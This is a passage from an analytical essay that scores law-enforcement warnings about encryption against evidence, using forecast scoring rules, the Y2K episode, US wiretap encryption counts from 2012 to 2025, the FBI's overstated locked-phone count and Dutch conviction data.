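If a warning correctly puts the risk of the worst case at 20 percent, the worst case still won't happen 80 percent of the time. Ten independent warnings like this would all miss about 11 percent of the time (0.8¹⁰ = 0.107). If the real risk was only 5 percent each time, all ten would miss about 60 percent of the time. Ten misses in a row are therefore fair evidence of exaggeration, but a single miss is very weak evidence, since it was 80 percent likely if the risk was 20 percent and 95 percent likely if the risk was 5 percent.

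This arithmetic works only if the ten warnings are independent, and the encryption warnings are not. Freeh's statements of 1995, 1996 and 1997 all concern the spread of strong encryption without key recovery, so they will mostly come true or fail together. If ten 20 percent warnings depend on one event, there is an 80 percent chance that all ten fail. Counting each speech separately would make the FBI's record look far worse than the evidence supports, or far better if the harm arrived.

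An official's worst case is better read as an upper percentile, a level of harm that the outcome should exceed at a known, low rate, because the official may not be saying that such harm is likely. If an official gives the 95th percentile of the harm in many different cases, the actual harm should exceed it in about one case in twenty. If it never does, the official has been setting the worst case too high, but this takes a long time to establish. An official whose percentiles are accurate still has about a 5 percent chance of going 59 cases in a row without the harm exceeding them.

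A scorer can still learn something from a single percentile forecast. For a 95th percentile, the standard penalty is 0.95 for each unit by which the outcome exceeds the forecast and 0.05 for each unit by which it falls short. If Freeh had said that, at worst, the share of homicides police solve would fall by ten percentage points, his penalty would have been 0.25 for a fall of five points and 4.75 for a fall of fifteen. If he had said forty points to be safe, his penalty for the five-point fall would have been 1.75. This rule penalizes an exaggerated worst case lightly, but the penalties add up over many forecasts. Taggart, Loveday and Griffiths (2021), in *A scoring framework for tiered warnings and multicategorical forecasts*, apply the same idea to weather warnings at Australia's Bureau of Meteorology, with scores based on a fixed percentile or the equivalent probability threshold.

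### When a false alarm is good policy

If a precaution costs $1 and prevents a loss of $20, it is worth taking whenever the probability of the loss is above 5 percent, because the expected loss without it is then more than $1. At a probability of 6 percent, acting on a hundred warnings would cost $100 and prevent an expected loss of $120, even though about 94 of the warnings would be false alarms.

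The threshold rises if the precaution works badly or costs more than its supporters admit. If key escrow prevented only half the loss, the threshold would be 10 percent. If it prevented the whole loss but cost 5, because thieves sometimes stole the spare keys, the threshold would be 25 percent. An FBI director who assumed the first case and a cryptographer who assumed the second could agree that the risk was 15 percent and still disagree about the law.

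Whoever gives the warning may also not pay the full cost of the precaution. An agency that bore a tenth of the cost of key escrow but took all the blame for a disaster would want to warn at a probability as low as 0.5 percent, which might be rational for the agency but bad for everyone else.

An official can justify alarm without inflating the probability. An official who believes the risk is 6 percent can honestly say so and add that this is high enough to act on. If nothing happens, the official scores 0.0036, which is excellent. An official who holds the same belief but says 60 percent, to make sure that Congress listens, scores 0.36. The advice to act was equally sound in both cases, but the second official misled Congress about the danger. Over many such warnings the inflation would be easy to see, because events with a stated probability of 60 percent would happen about 6 percent of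 the time. Officials who say only that something "could" happen can't be checked this way, because they give no probability.

Judging forecasters only after disasters encourages them to exaggerate. Lerch and colleagues simulated 10,000 outcomes and compared a forecaster who made the best possible use of the available information with an "extremist" who always forecast far too high. Across all outcomes, the extremist's average squared error was about ten times as large (6.96 against 0.67). Among the highest 5 percent of outcomes, the extremist's error was smaller (1.61 against 2.12).

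Forecasters can face severe pressure to warn. In 2012, an Italian court sentenced six scientists to prison for failing to warn of the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake, which killed 309 people, and they were not finally cleared until 2015. Judging forecasters only by the disasters they missed is unfair, but so is collecting only the warnings that failed, which would make any agency look foolish. Choosing the forecasts by a fixed rule before looking up the outcomes helps avoid both problems.

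### Warnings that prevent what they predict

Proper scoring rules assume that the forecast has no effect on the event. A successful warning breaks this assumption. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) show in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* that when a forecast can change the outcome, a forecaster generally gets the best expected score by reporting something other than what they believe.

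Suppose a disaster has a 40 percent chance if nobody warns of it, and each ten points of stated probability prompts enough precaution to cut that chance by three points. A forecast of about 31 percent would then be exactly right, with an expected Brier score of 0.213. But the forecaster can get a slightly better (lower) score, 0.211, by exaggerating the risk to 34 percent, because the extra precaution makes the disaster less likely and the outcome easier to predict. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, likewise found that strictly proper scoring rules do not stop experts from manipulating events through their predictions.

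One way around this is to ask for two probabilities, one if people take the precaution and one if they do not, and to score the one whose condition is met. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) extends ordinary scoring rules to such forecasts. But if everyone takes the precaution, the forecast for the case without it cannot be scored.

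The year 2000 computer problem is the best-known case. Many programs stored years as two digits and would confuse 2000 with 1900. Forecasters warned of power cuts, bank failures and worse, and the world spent an estimated $300 billion to $500 billion on repairs and preparations. The faults in January 2000 were mostly minor. The U.S. Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem concluded in *Y2K Aftermath* (2000) that the effort had been justified, while the economist John Quiggin concluded in *The Y2K scare* (2005) that most of the money had been wasted. Both views are consistent with a quiet January in countries that had prepared thoroughly, so deciding between them requires other evidence.

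The obvious evidence comes from places that prepared less for Y2K. Quiggin points to Italy, whose official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and to small firms and schools that had made few repairs. None of them suffered much. The Senate committee admitted that the low level of disruption abroad was "somewhat surprising", which counts against its forecast.

But Italy is a weaker comparison than Quiggin suggests. In *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (2017), Martyn Thomas quotes estimates that Italy spent $2.5 billion in 1999, about half as much per telephone line as the United States. He also argues that late starters benefited from repair tools and corrected software that others had already paid for. Small firms are a better test, but they had no reason to report faults they fixed quickly.

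Engineers could also test unrepaired systems by setting their clocks forward. When Chrysler tried this at an assembly plant in 1997, the security system would not let anyone in or out. In a similar test at a Swedish nuclear plant, computers shut down the reactor. The faults were real, but they would not necessarily have caused a catastrophe. Three weeks before 1 January 2000, Ross Anderson (1999) reported in *The Millennium Bug* that none of the bugs found at Cambridge University would have seriously disrupted its work, even if staff had ignored them. He had given warnings himself, so his change of mind deserves some weight.

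Some of the forecasts behind the main warning could be checked separately. In late 1998 and early 1999, experts expected 2 to 3 percent of embedded chips, the small processors inside equipment such as lifts and pumps, to fail. According to the Senate committee, tests in late 1999 suggested a rate of 0.001 percent. The earlier figure was at least 2,000 times too high, and repairs probably don't explain a gap that large. The consultancy Gartner had also estimated that 35 percent of all failures would occur during 1999. Quiggin reports that no critical system failed that year and argues that the best estimate for 2000 was therefore zero, even without further repairs. His conclusion is slightly too strong, because repairs before 1999 may also have prevented failures that year.

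Computerworld's *U.S. Congress Backs Federal Efforts on Y2K* (2000) quotes Stephen Horn, who chaired a House inquiry, arguing that the work must have been necessary because private companies had also spent heavily, and their boards would not have permitted waste. Quiggin's account of the incentives undermines this argument, because companies had nearly as much reason as governments to overspend. Managers risked blame and lawsuits if they advised waiting and something broke, but could credit the spending if they advised it and nothing broke.

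On balance, the warnings were right that faults were widespread but greatly overstated the probability of general collapse. Thomas, who had led the accounting firm Deloitte's international Y2K business and has reason to defend the work, concedes that suppliers and consultants exaggerated the threat partly to make sales. Repairing the most important systems may still have been worth the money. One unnoticed fault caused a hospital computer system to give more than 150 pregnant women the wrong results from Down's syndrome screening.

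### A protocol for scoring warnings

Lehner and colleagues developed a method for scoring forecasts written in ordinary language. They extracted 237 predicted events from 14 documents on international politics, including two American intelligence estimates. Several readers estimated the probability that the document implied for each event, regardless of their own beliefs. Other people, who had not seen the documents, judged whether the events had happened. When two judges both gave an answer, they agreed 79 percent of the time, which implies that each was right about 88 percent of the time. For the 187 events that the judges could settle, the inferred probabilities differed from the observed frequencies by 11 percentage points on average. That is slightly better than Tetlock's experts did when they gave numerical probabilities, so vague forecasts can be scored with reasonable results.

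The method needs some changes for encryption, mainly because Lehner and colleagues left out conditional forecasts and most of the encryption warnings are conditional. An adapted version has six steps:

1. Choose the speakers, dates and types of document in advance, and collect every warning that fits, including repetitions. Treat repetitions of one forecast as a single forecast.
2. Split compound claims into their adoption, access, case and crime steps.
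3. Write the resolution criteria, meaning the measure, threshold and date, before looking at the data. Say what would satisfy the condition, and set the forecast aside if that never happens.
4. Remove the speaker's name and employer, and ask at least three coders what probability the words imply. Keep the highest and lowest answers as well as the average.
5. Have different people judge the outcomes without seeing the forecasts.
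6. Score each forecast at several dates, such as five, ten and twenty years after its condition was met.

Anderson's forecast of July 1998 shows why the criteria matter even when the forecaster gives numbers. He put the chance of serious national disruption from the year 2000 problem at 5 percent, lesser but significant disruption at 15 percent, indirect disruption through business failures overseas at 60 percent, and no measurable damage at 20 percent. He scores 0.0025 on serious disruption, close to perfect. On no measurable damage, he scores 0.64 if that was the result, far worse than a coin toss, but 0.04 if a few days of rejected credit cards count as measurable damage.

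Coders should give a separate probability for each of several dates, because a real danger can take years to appear. An event with a 5 percent chance each year has about a 23 percent chance of happening within five years, 40 percent within ten and 64 percent within twenty. The scores for these dates overlap heavily, so three bad scores are not three independent failures.

Hiding the speaker's name will not always work, because anyone who has followed the Crypto Wars will recognise Freeh's best-known lines. Language models could code many more statements than people can, but the famous ones are probably in their training data too, and models differ in how they interpret probability words. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) tested 19 models on 11 expressions of probability. Interpretations of "possible" varied the most, and a few models matched words to numbers no better than chance. A scorer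 who uses models should check them against human coders and report where they differ.

### The problem of hindsight

Critics can object that hindsight may bias how old forecasts are scored. Freeh didn't say how much harm would count as "devastate", so scorers who know how American policing fared can choose the reading that makes him right or wrong.

Lehner and colleagues checked whether hindsight had influenced their readers. For 11 of their documents, the readers inferred probabilities years after the events. For the other three, they did so at the start of the forecast period. If hindsight had influenced the readers, the first group of forecasts should have looked more accurate. Calibration was almost the same in both groups, and the forecasts whose probabilities were inferred in advance separated events that happened from events that did not by 37 percentage points, compared with 15 for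 the others.

This evidence is encouraging but limited. Only 52 of the forecasts were coded in advance, and they came from different documents, which may have been better than the others. Few readers would remember how a minor prediction about Sudan turned out, but coders of the encryption warnings will know that the United States never adopted key escrow and that its police still solve crimes.

A scorer can guard against hindsight in other ways. The scorer can read "will" and "could" as Wark's respondents did. They gave their readings about three decades before Freeh testified, so their answers cannot reflect how his forecasts turned out. The scorer can also apply the same translations and thresholds to the confident predictions of the FBI's opponents, and can publish the result for every reasonable reading. If Freeh's forecast fails whether "devastate" means a fall of five points or twenty,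 hindsight about the threshold did not produce that result. If it fails at five points but passes at four, his words were too vague to score.

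## Official counts of encrypted wiretaps and locked phones

The officials who warned that police would lose access to readable evidence named no figure that could prove them right or wrong. Congress created such a figure in 2000, when it amended the wiretap law to require that an existing annual report also give the number of wiretaps that encountered encryption and the number in which encryption kept police from reading what they had intercepted. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Wiretap Report 2000* was the first edition to include these counts, and it covered a year with 1,190 completed wiretaps.

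Judges report each wiretap they authorise to the Administrative Office of the federal courts, and prosecutors report the results, including any encryption. The office gains nothing from a high or low count of encrypted wiretaps, although the prosecutors who supply the answers might. According to the office's index page, *Wiretap Reports*, the count leaves out interceptions under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which governs surveillance of spies and suspected foreign terrorists. It therefore can't test Comey's 2015 forecast that the FBI would become less able to stop terrorism.

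### The wiretap count from 2000 to 2025

In the first twelve years of the count, from 2000 to 2011, police encountered encryption in 109 cases and read the messages in every one, according to The Verge Today's *Government wiretaps foiled by encryption for the first time*. Freeh had reported 17 frustrated FBI intercepts for 1995 and 1996. Those may have included national security surveillance, which would explain some of the difference. Still, it is striking that no failures were recorded for more than a decade once somebody other than the FBI was counting.

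The first failures in the courts' series came in 2012, when police encountered encryption in 15 of 3,395 wiretaps and could not read the messages in 4. State police failed in nine wiretaps the next year, a record at the time, as Dissent (2014) noted in *Rising Use of Encryption Foiled the Cops a Record 9 Times*. In 2015, police encountered encryption in only 13 wiretaps. Seven were state wiretaps, none of which police could decipher, and six were federal, of which they could not decrypt four, as quoted in Engadget's *US wiretap operations encountering encryption fell in 2015* (2016).

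The number of state wiretaps that encountered encryption rose from 7 in 2015 to 146 in 2018 and 343 in 2019, according to the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2021) and figures in Engadget. The rise followed WhatsApp's switch to end-to-end encryption in April 2016, as Denning and Baugh would have expected.

The figures below for 2019 onwards come from the office's annual reports, *Wiretap Report 2019* through *Wiretap Report 2025*. The last column leaves out wiretaps that a judge reported to the office but the prosecutor did not.

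| Year | Wiretaps authorised | Met encryption | Police could not decrypt | Failures as share of all | Failures as share of those with a prosecutor's report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 3,395 | 15 | 4 | 0.1% | n/a |
| 2015 | 4,148 | 13 | 11 | 0.3% | n/a |
| 2019 | 3,225 | 464 | 438 | 13.6% | 21.2% |
| 2020 | 2,377 | 398 | 383 | 16.1% | 21.6% |
| 2021 | 2,245 | 359 | 332 | 14.8% | 18.8% |
| 2022 | 2,406 | 478 | 441 | 18.3% | 21.9% |
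| 2023 | 2,101 | 472 | 425 | 20.2% | 24.8% |
| 2024 | 2,297 | 608 | 533 | 23.2% | 30.6% |
| 2025 | 1,735 | 525 | 486 | 28.0% | 34.6% |

Police now fail to get around encryption in more than 90% of the wiretaps where they encounter it. They succeeded in 11 of 15 such wiretaps in 2012, but in only 39 of 525 in 2025.

Prosecutors report encryption on a form, which the office did not have for 329 wiretaps in 2025. The usual calculation, 486 out of 1,735, treats all of those wiretaps as free of encryption. Leaving them out gives 486 out of 1,406, or 34.6 percent, which assumes that they were like the rest. They may have differed, because the office says that some prosecutors delay their reports to protect a continuing investigation, and those investigations could involve larger and more careful criminal groups. The true share would be 28 percent if police had failed in none of the 329 wiretaps,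 and 47 percent if they had failed in all of them.

In the raw figures, the share of failures rose from 13.6 percent in 2019 to 18.3 percent in 2022. Excluding wiretaps with missing reports, the share hardly changed over those years, and nearly all of the increase since 2019 came after 2022. Federal reporting was especially incomplete in 2019, when prosecutors had not reported on 938 of 1,417 federal wiretaps. The number of federal wiretaps that encountered encryption rose from 121 that year to 296 in 2025, partly because more prosecutors filed reports. Among federal wiretaps with a prosecutor's report, the share that encountered encryption still rose from 25 to 47 percent.

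A failure in this table is often partial. The law requires officials to report whether encryption prevented police from obtaining the plain text of the communications they intercepted, and a wiretap on one phone can pick up ordinary calls and text messages along with WhatsApp data that police can't read. A prosecutor could truthfully record a failure even if detectives had listened to hundreds of useful calls. Voice lines remain the most common target, at 49 percent of the wiretaps that police installed in 2025. In each of the 486 failures, police were unable to read at least some of what they intercepted, but nobody publishes how much.

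### How the verdict depends on the date

Journalists who looked at these figures in 2015 and 2016 thought the figures refuted the FBI. The Intercept published *FBI Keeps Telling Purely Theoretical Encryption Horror Stories* in September 2015, two months after Comey and Yates testified. In June 2016, when the courts released the figures for 2015, it published *Official Tally of Wiretaps Belies Government Scare Stories About Encryption* and reported that state wiretaps had increased by 21 percent in a year while the number that encountered encryption had fallen from 22 to 7. Engadget drew much the same conclusion.

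Four years later, by contrast, Kochman (2020) reported in *Wiretaps Of Encrypted Messages Reached New High In 2019* that state investigators were encountering encryption at an "uncharted rate" and could almost never decipher the messages.

The sceptics of 2016 were partly right. Yates and Comey had told the Senate that encryption was already doing significant harm, and 11 failures in 4,148 wiretaps are poor support for that claim, at least for live interception. But the sceptics were wrong to treat the same number as evidence against the officials' forecast. The 2015 figures covered a year that ended before WhatsApp finished its switch to encryption, and a count of past wiretaps could not show what would happen once a billion people had encrypted messages by default.

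A scorer who followed the protocol for scoring warnings would have avoided this by fixing the dates first. Phones began to meet the forecasts' condition in 2014, so the five-year and ten-year dates are 2019 and 2024. If the scorer had restated the claim as "police will fail to decrypt in at least a tenth of wiretaps" and read "will" as 95 percent, the forecast would have scored 0.90 on the 2015 figures, which is a very poor score, and 0.0025 on the 2019 figures.

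The choice of threshold matters less than the date of the check. The failures passed 10 percent of all wiretaps by 2019 and 25 percent in 2025 (2024 if missing reports are left out), but they have not reached half. So for wiretaps, the access claim holds up as a prediction of a moderate loss of access but not an extreme one. Litt's prediction that wiretaps "would be nullified" is still wrong if read literally. Even if police had failed in all 329 unreported wiretaps of 2025, 53 percent of that year's wiretaps would have been unaffected, and the year's wiretaps had led to 5,633 arrests by the end of December.

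Secondary accounts can make the early low point look lower than it was. The law firm Zuckerman Spaeder states in its summary of the reports that police failed to decrypt only 4 of the 13 encrypted wiretaps in 2015. The 4 includes only federal wiretaps, and adding the seven state failures brings the total to 11.

### The wiretaps nobody asked for

Amy Hess, who ran the FBI's science and technology branch, disputed the low counts before most sceptics cited them. According to a 2015 article in The Intercept, she said the figures rest on a "fallacy" because agents who expect a suspect to use an encrypted device do not pursue a wiretap. The counts leave out wiretaps that agents never request.

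Dropping wiretaps that encryption would block can greatly lower the official failure rate. Suppose agents consider 1,000 wiretaps, and 400 of the suspects use only encrypted apps. If the agents drop 360 of those 400, they apply for 640 wiretaps and fail in 40. The official failure rate would be about 6 percent, although encryption would have blocked 40 percent of the wiretaps that agents wanted.

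But Hess's objection could mean that encryption was a small problem for wiretaps in 2015 rather than a tiny one, and probably not that it was a large one. If encryption would have blocked a tenth of the wiretaps agents wanted that year, they must have foreseen the problem and dropped about 98 percent of those cases for it to show up in only 11 of 4,148 wiretaps, which is hard to believe. If it would have blocked 1 percent, they would have needed to drop only about three-quarters, which is plausible.

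The later figures also show that many agents do apply for wiretaps when the suspect uses encryption, or at least that they don't learn about the encryption in time. Presumably a wiretap is often still worth having for the suspect's ordinary calls. This weakens the claim that agents always behave as Hess described, though some may well do so.

If Hess was right, the number of wiretaps should have fallen as encryption spread, and it did. Judges authorised 4,148 in 2015 and 1,735 in 2025, a fall of 58 percent. The courts and the agencies have recorded several other causes for the fall, so adding all of it to the failures gives a far too high estimate of what encryption blocked, at 70 percent of the wiretaps police would otherwise have had.

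More than a third of the fall happened in 2020, and the Administrative Office attributes that year's drop mainly to the pandemic. Some of the drop may be due to missing paperwork, since California was one of the top two states in 2019 and ranked first in 2021 but was not listed among the top six for 2020. In 2025 the Drug Enforcement Administration's wiretaps fell from 1,157 to 416. This was more than the entire national decrease, because the combined total for all other agencies rose. The agency said the drop came after it had cleared a historic backlog the year before. Wiretaps by the Department of Homeland Security's investigations office fell from 133 to 23, which the office attributed to government shutdowns, changed priorities and the loss of staff.

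Since 2021 the office has also left out wiretaps whose paperwork fails its quality checks. The 2020 report has no such rule, so part of the decline since 2015 may come from this rule.

These explanations do not account for everything. A pandemic should cause a dip and a recovery, but the total never got back above 2,406. The drug agency's backlog explains why 2024 was high but not the long decline, since the agency describes 2025 as its normal level. A lawyer in The Indiana Lawyer's *Use of wiretap laws changing as civil claims seemingly become more common* suspected that apps such as WhatsApp and Snapchat had made wiretaps "ineffectual", but he was guessing at why arrests and convictions were falling. Encryption probably discouraged some requests, but nobody can say how many because no agency publishes a record of the wiretaps that agents considered and dropped.

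Hess's objection was a fair criticism of the numbers, but it was also convenient for the FBI, because officials could keep making the warning when the numbers contradicted it. At the same event Kiran Raj, a Justice Department lawyer, accepted that officials had "to provide the sense of a scale", but neither he nor Hess announced a plan to do so. Denning and Baugh had asked the Senate for almost exactly the missing data eighteen years earlier.

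### Errors in the returns

In 2021 the Federal Judicial Center, the federal courts' research agency, examined how the courts oversee surveillance. According to The Markup's *Federal Study Acknowledges Failures in Police Surveillance Oversight* (2021), the study found that the reporting system is full of inaccuracies and that its requirements have not kept up with newer technology, such as devices that imitate phone masts to collect data from nearby phones. The public and Congress therefore cannot tell how often police collect text messages and phone data. The Markup also reports that the judiciary had never before publicly admitted such failings. The study is persuasive partly because the courts were criticising their own work.

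The forms cover several generations of technology. Slides from the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts about the 2019 figures list digital pagers and fax machines as methods of electronic surveillance, alongside mobile applications such as WhatsApp. A prosecutor who intercepts a phone line that also carries WhatsApp data has some discretion over how to classify the wiretap and whether to report it as encrypted.

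Some mistakes in the published reports are easy to spot. The 2023 edition gives an average cost of $1.7 million per wiretap, up from about $100,000 the year before, because Suffolk County in New York reported costs in the billions. The county reported $354,940,034 for one 180-day drug wiretap. The same edition counts 3,115 narcotics wiretaps out of 5,127 in 2013 and gives the share as 87 percent, but it is 61 percent. The office's quality checks let the $354,940,034 figure through, so they could certainly miss an unticked box about encryption.

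Late reports are a bigger problem when comparing years. The total for 2012 was first published as 3,395, but it had grown to 4,979 by the 2022 edition as overdue forms arrived. The 52 percent decrease from 2012 to 2022 reported in that edition therefore compares a total that includes a decade of late reports with a newly published one. The first-published totals for both years give a decrease of 29 percent. The 58 percent fall from 2015 to 2025 does not have this flaw, because its 2015 total, 4,148, is the same figure that Engadget printed in 2016.

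None of these errors could plausibly produce a rise from 11 failures to 486, but they mean that a change of a few percentage points between neighbouring years may not be significant.

The count also doesn't distinguish the ways police get round encryption. If they break into a suspect's phone and read the messages there, encryption in transit no longer protects those messages. TechRepublic's *FBI Pegasus Records Expose a Blind Spot in US Spyware Oversight* (2026) reports that the courts will add a separate category for wiretaps that use spyware or other hacking, starting with activity in 2028. The first figures should appear in 2029 and will show how often police can break in with tools they buy or build, which is the main alternative to the guaranteed access that officials have requested.

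The new category will cover only live interception. Hacking a phone to copy messages already stored on it is a search, which requires a different kind of warrant and is not counted in the Wiretap Report. In December 2022, Senator Ron Wyden asked the FBI how many remote searches it conducted each year and how many devices they affected. The category will also exclude tools that an agency tests but never uses. FBI staff drafted guidelines in May 2021 for possible use of Pegasus, spyware made by an Israeli company, and were ordered to stop that July. The court records do not establish that the bureau used it in any investigation.

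### The FBI's count of locked phones

By the time the wiretap figures began to rise, the debate had largely moved from communications in transit to data "at rest" on a device, a change that the Congressional Research Service's *Law Enforcement and Technology* traces. No court or statistical office counts locked phones, so for several years the main national count was the FBI's own.

Christopher Wray, who became FBI director in 2017, told Congress and the public that in the fiscal year ending in September 2017 the bureau had been unable to open 7,775 devices it had legal authority to search, more than half of those it had tried. Other senior officials repeated the number, and Wray called the matter an urgent public safety issue.

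In May 2018 the Washington Post reported that the FBI had inflated its published count of locked phones by counting some more than once, because it drew on three separate databases. The bureau acknowledged that programming errors had caused "significant over-counting". An internal estimate put the true figure at about 1,200, less than a sixth of the published count.

Counting the same phones in more than one database can't explain the whole overcount. Even if every phone had appeared once in each of the three databases, 7,775 entries would correspond to about 2,590 phones. An estimate of 1,200 implies that some phones also appeared repeatedly within a single database, or that the count had other faults. The claim that the FBI failed to access more than half of the devices it tried is just as doubtful. If 7,775 failures were more than half, the FBI tried at most about 15,500 devices. With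 1,200 failures, the failure rate would be 8 percent, but the errors may have inflated the number of attempts too.

The FBI promised an audit but does not appear to have published a corrected total, so the internal estimate from 2018 is still the best figure available. Even 1,200 phones in a year is a serious number for investigators, and about a hundred times the number of failed wiretaps in 2015. That gives the access claim some support, and an accurate count might have served the FBI's argument reasonably well.

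There is no good evidence that anyone at the FBI invented the figure, and the bureau admitted the error after discovering it. More likely, nobody checked a number that suited the bureau. If the same software had counted 180 locked phones instead of 1,200, officials preparing the director's testimony would probably have asked what had gone wrong. Journalists could question the wiretap figures because the courts publish them by jurisdiction every year, but they had no way to check the phone count, and it went uncorrected until the FBI corrected it.

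### The San Bernardino iPhone

In a March 2018 report, the Justice Department's Inspector General examined a more serious suspicion, that the FBI had been able to open the San Bernardino attacker's iPhone all along and had wanted a legal precedent. The FBI had obtained an order against Apple in February 2016. Six weeks later it opened the phone with an outside company's tool and dropped the case, which led some critics to that conclusion.

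The Inspector General found no evidence of that. The FBI had no working method when Comey testified to Congress that it could not open the phone, or when prosecutors first went to court, so officials' statements were accurate when they made them.

Senior officials wrongly believed that the FBI's technical staff had already tried everyone who might help. The unit in charge of unlocking the phone had not properly consulted another FBI unit, which specialised in remote hacking and worked largely on national security cases. The head of that unit learned that help was needed at a meeting on 11 February, five days before the court order. He began contacting suppliers and knew of one that was already about 90 percent of the way to a solution. That company demonstrated its method to the FBI in March.

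Poor communication explains part of the delay. Some staff thought they could not use national security tools in a criminal case, where a court might force the government to reveal them. But the Inspector General also recorded that the first unit had a reason not to look very hard, because officials regarded the phone as the "poster child" for the going dark problem and a win against Apple would have helped the FBI with every locked iPhone after it. When the outside company unlocked the phone, the head of the unlocking unit was unhappy that the court case could not continue, and asked his colleague why he had done it.

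The inquiry began after Hess raised concerns that the unit's chief might have known of a solution and kept quiet to get a favourable ruling. The Inspector General did not find that anyone had hidden an existing capability. Her complaint went against her own interest, because it concerned her own branch and damaged the FBI's best-known case for guaranteed access. It therefore deserves more trust than her objection to the wiretap figures, which helped the bureau, although that objection was also partly right.

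In this case the incentive seems to have affected how widely staff searched for a way in, and officials could then truthfully tell Congress that they had none. An audit of the FBI's phone count would face the same difficulty. Removing the duplicates would give the number of phones that examiners had failed to open, but a tool that another unit had, or that a supplier had nearly finished, might have opened some of them.

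## Surveys of investigators, court outcomes and crime rates

The wiretap counts support a moderate version of the access claim, but they can't show whether cases failed or serious crime rose as a result. No government appears to publish how many investigations encryption has stopped, so evidence on those two questions has to come from police surveys, court judgments and national crime figures.

### What investigators call their biggest obstacle

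*Low-Hanging Fruit*, a July 2018 study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, examined how American police obtain digital evidence. Jennifer Daskal, a law professor, and William Carter of CSIS wrote it after commissioning a survey of federal, state and local officers across the country and spending a year interviewing police, lawyers, technology companies and civil society groups. They reported that problems with digital evidence affected more than a third of cases.

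The officers' main complaint was about finding out which company held the data they wanted, not about encryption. Thirty percent had trouble with this, and 25 percent had trouble getting the data once they knew, according to Fortune's *Police Are Increasingly Asking Tech Companies for Digital Evidence on Mobile Phones* (2018). These seem to be the shares who named each problem as their biggest, because *Low-Hanging Fruit*, which the study's researchers wrote for Just Security, says that more than half of the officers put one of the two first. ACEDS's *ACCESS DENIED* reports that another 19 percent said their top problem was getting data off a device.

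The officers had some reason to put encryption first, since their leaders were asking Congress for guaranteed access at the time. Kris (2018), in *Sound Recommendations on Digital Evidence and Law Enforcement*, notes that police sometimes worry that attention to other problems will reduce the pressure to deal with encryption. These incentives make the officers' answers more credible. Kris, a former assistant attorney general, discloses that his consulting firm advises technology companies.

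The survey is a poor measure of encryption, though, and the report explicitly avoided the subject. A locked phone presumably counts as a problem with a device, but an officer who asks WhatsApp for an encrypted message and gets nothing could reasonably call that trouble obtaining data from a provider. The share of officers whose biggest problem was encryption could therefore be higher or lower than 19 percent.

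The most common obstacle may also not be the most damaging. An officer who sends a request to the wrong company can send another, but a message that nobody can decrypt may stay unread permanently. An investigator who met the first problem every week and the second twice a year might name the first as the bigger problem, even if only the second had ever ended a case.

A survey in the summer of 2026 used the method of a 2018 American study to question police, most of them managers, in seven European countries. The two greatest hurdles were again locating data and obtaining it, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Digital Evidence in Europe* (2026). More than a third of the respondents did not feel adequately trained to handle digital evidence. The centre's announcement gives neither the number of respondents nor a rank for encryption.

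Europol and Eurojust, the EU's agency for cooperation between prosecutors, ran a larger survey, which collected 197 responses from police in EU countries between August and November 2025. Their *SIRIUS Electronic Evidence Situation Report 2025* (2026) gives the main complaints as slow legal assistance between governments, companies' differing rules, partial answers, difficulty working out how to send a request, and long waits. Encryption is not among the obstacles listed, even though 56 percent of respondents counted messaging apps among the services most relevant to their investigations.

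Europol has pressed for access to encrypted messages, so it had no obvious reason to leave encryption out. But the question covered only requests to foreign companies. Officers most wanted connection logs, telephone numbers and the internet addresses used at registration, and end-to-end encryption doesn't hide any of these from the company.

Surveys that ask about devices report more problems. Cellebrite, an Israeli firm that sells tools for extracting data from phones, reports in its *Industry Trends Report* (2026) that 56 percent of devices arrive locked. The survey covered 1,200 law enforcement practitioners in 63 countries, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Smartphones Now Involved in Nearly Every Police Investigation*. In Cellebrite's *2025 Industry Trends Survey* (2025), 52 percent said that encrypted apps complicated their examinations. Cellebrite makes money from locked phones,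 and investigators may later unlock a phone that arrives locked. The figures show that encryption often causes delay and extra work, but not how many cases failed.

Police have had trouble supplying that number themselves. Computer Weekly's *Europol seeks evidence of encryption on crime enforcement* reports that a European Commission working group acknowledged it had struggled to "quantify" the problem because the data could not be collected. Governments in the EU have since been asked for examples of investigations that encryption frustrated. Such examples can prove that these cases exist, but not how common they are, because nobody is collecting the cases in which encryption made no difference.

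The same limit applies to *The Key to Lawful Access* (Mack 2020), a master's thesis by a Secret Service agent. Mack reviewed incidents in which access to data helped investigators and others in which the lack of it did harm, including an attack by a member of the Saudi military on a naval base in Florida. He concluded that hacking, metadata (records of who contacted whom, and when), compelled passcodes and cloud backups could not replace guaranteed access, even in combination. His cases are good evidence that each alternative sometimes fails, but they don't show how often all of them fail in the same case.

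### Convictions in the Dutch courts

Hartel and van Wegberg (2022) used court records for a more systematic test in *Going dark?*, examining whether Dutch courts were less likely to convict defendants who had used end-to-end encryption. Dutch district courts published 25,366 criminal judgments from 2015 to 2020, about 5 percent of all their criminal judgments and mostly for serious crimes. The researchers found 6,619 relevant judgments and analysed 1,345 of them in three groups.

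Offenders in one group had used WhatsApp, and those in another had used what the study calls PGP phones, after the encryption program Pretty Good Privacy. Specialised companies sell these expensive handsets, stripped of non-essential hardware and software, to people who badly want secrecy. Offenders in the comparison group had used neither, but police had used at least one special technical power, such as tapping a line, reading a seized phone or tracing a phone through cell towers.

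| Group | Judgments | Convicted | Acquitted | Conviction rate | Police used special powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp | 437 | 405 | 22 | 94.8% | 59.5% |
| Dedicated encrypted phone | 439 | 397 | 28 | 93.4% | 80.2% |
| Comparison | 469 | 395 | 35 | 91.9% | 100% (by design) |

The conviction rates leave out 63 procedural judgments, such as extradition requests. Both groups that used encryption had slightly higher conviction rates than the comparison group, but the differences could be due to chance. If the true rates were identical, samples of this size would differ at least this much about 21 percent of the time (p = 0.21).

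A result like this can also mean that a study was too small to detect a real effect. The margin of error on the difference between the dedicated phones and the comparison group is about 3.5 percentage points either way, so the data are hard to reconcile with a conviction rate more than about two points lower for users of encrypted phones. The real margin is somewhat wider because the 439 judgments came from only 196 investigations, and defendants in the same investigation tend to be convicted or acquitted on similar evidence.

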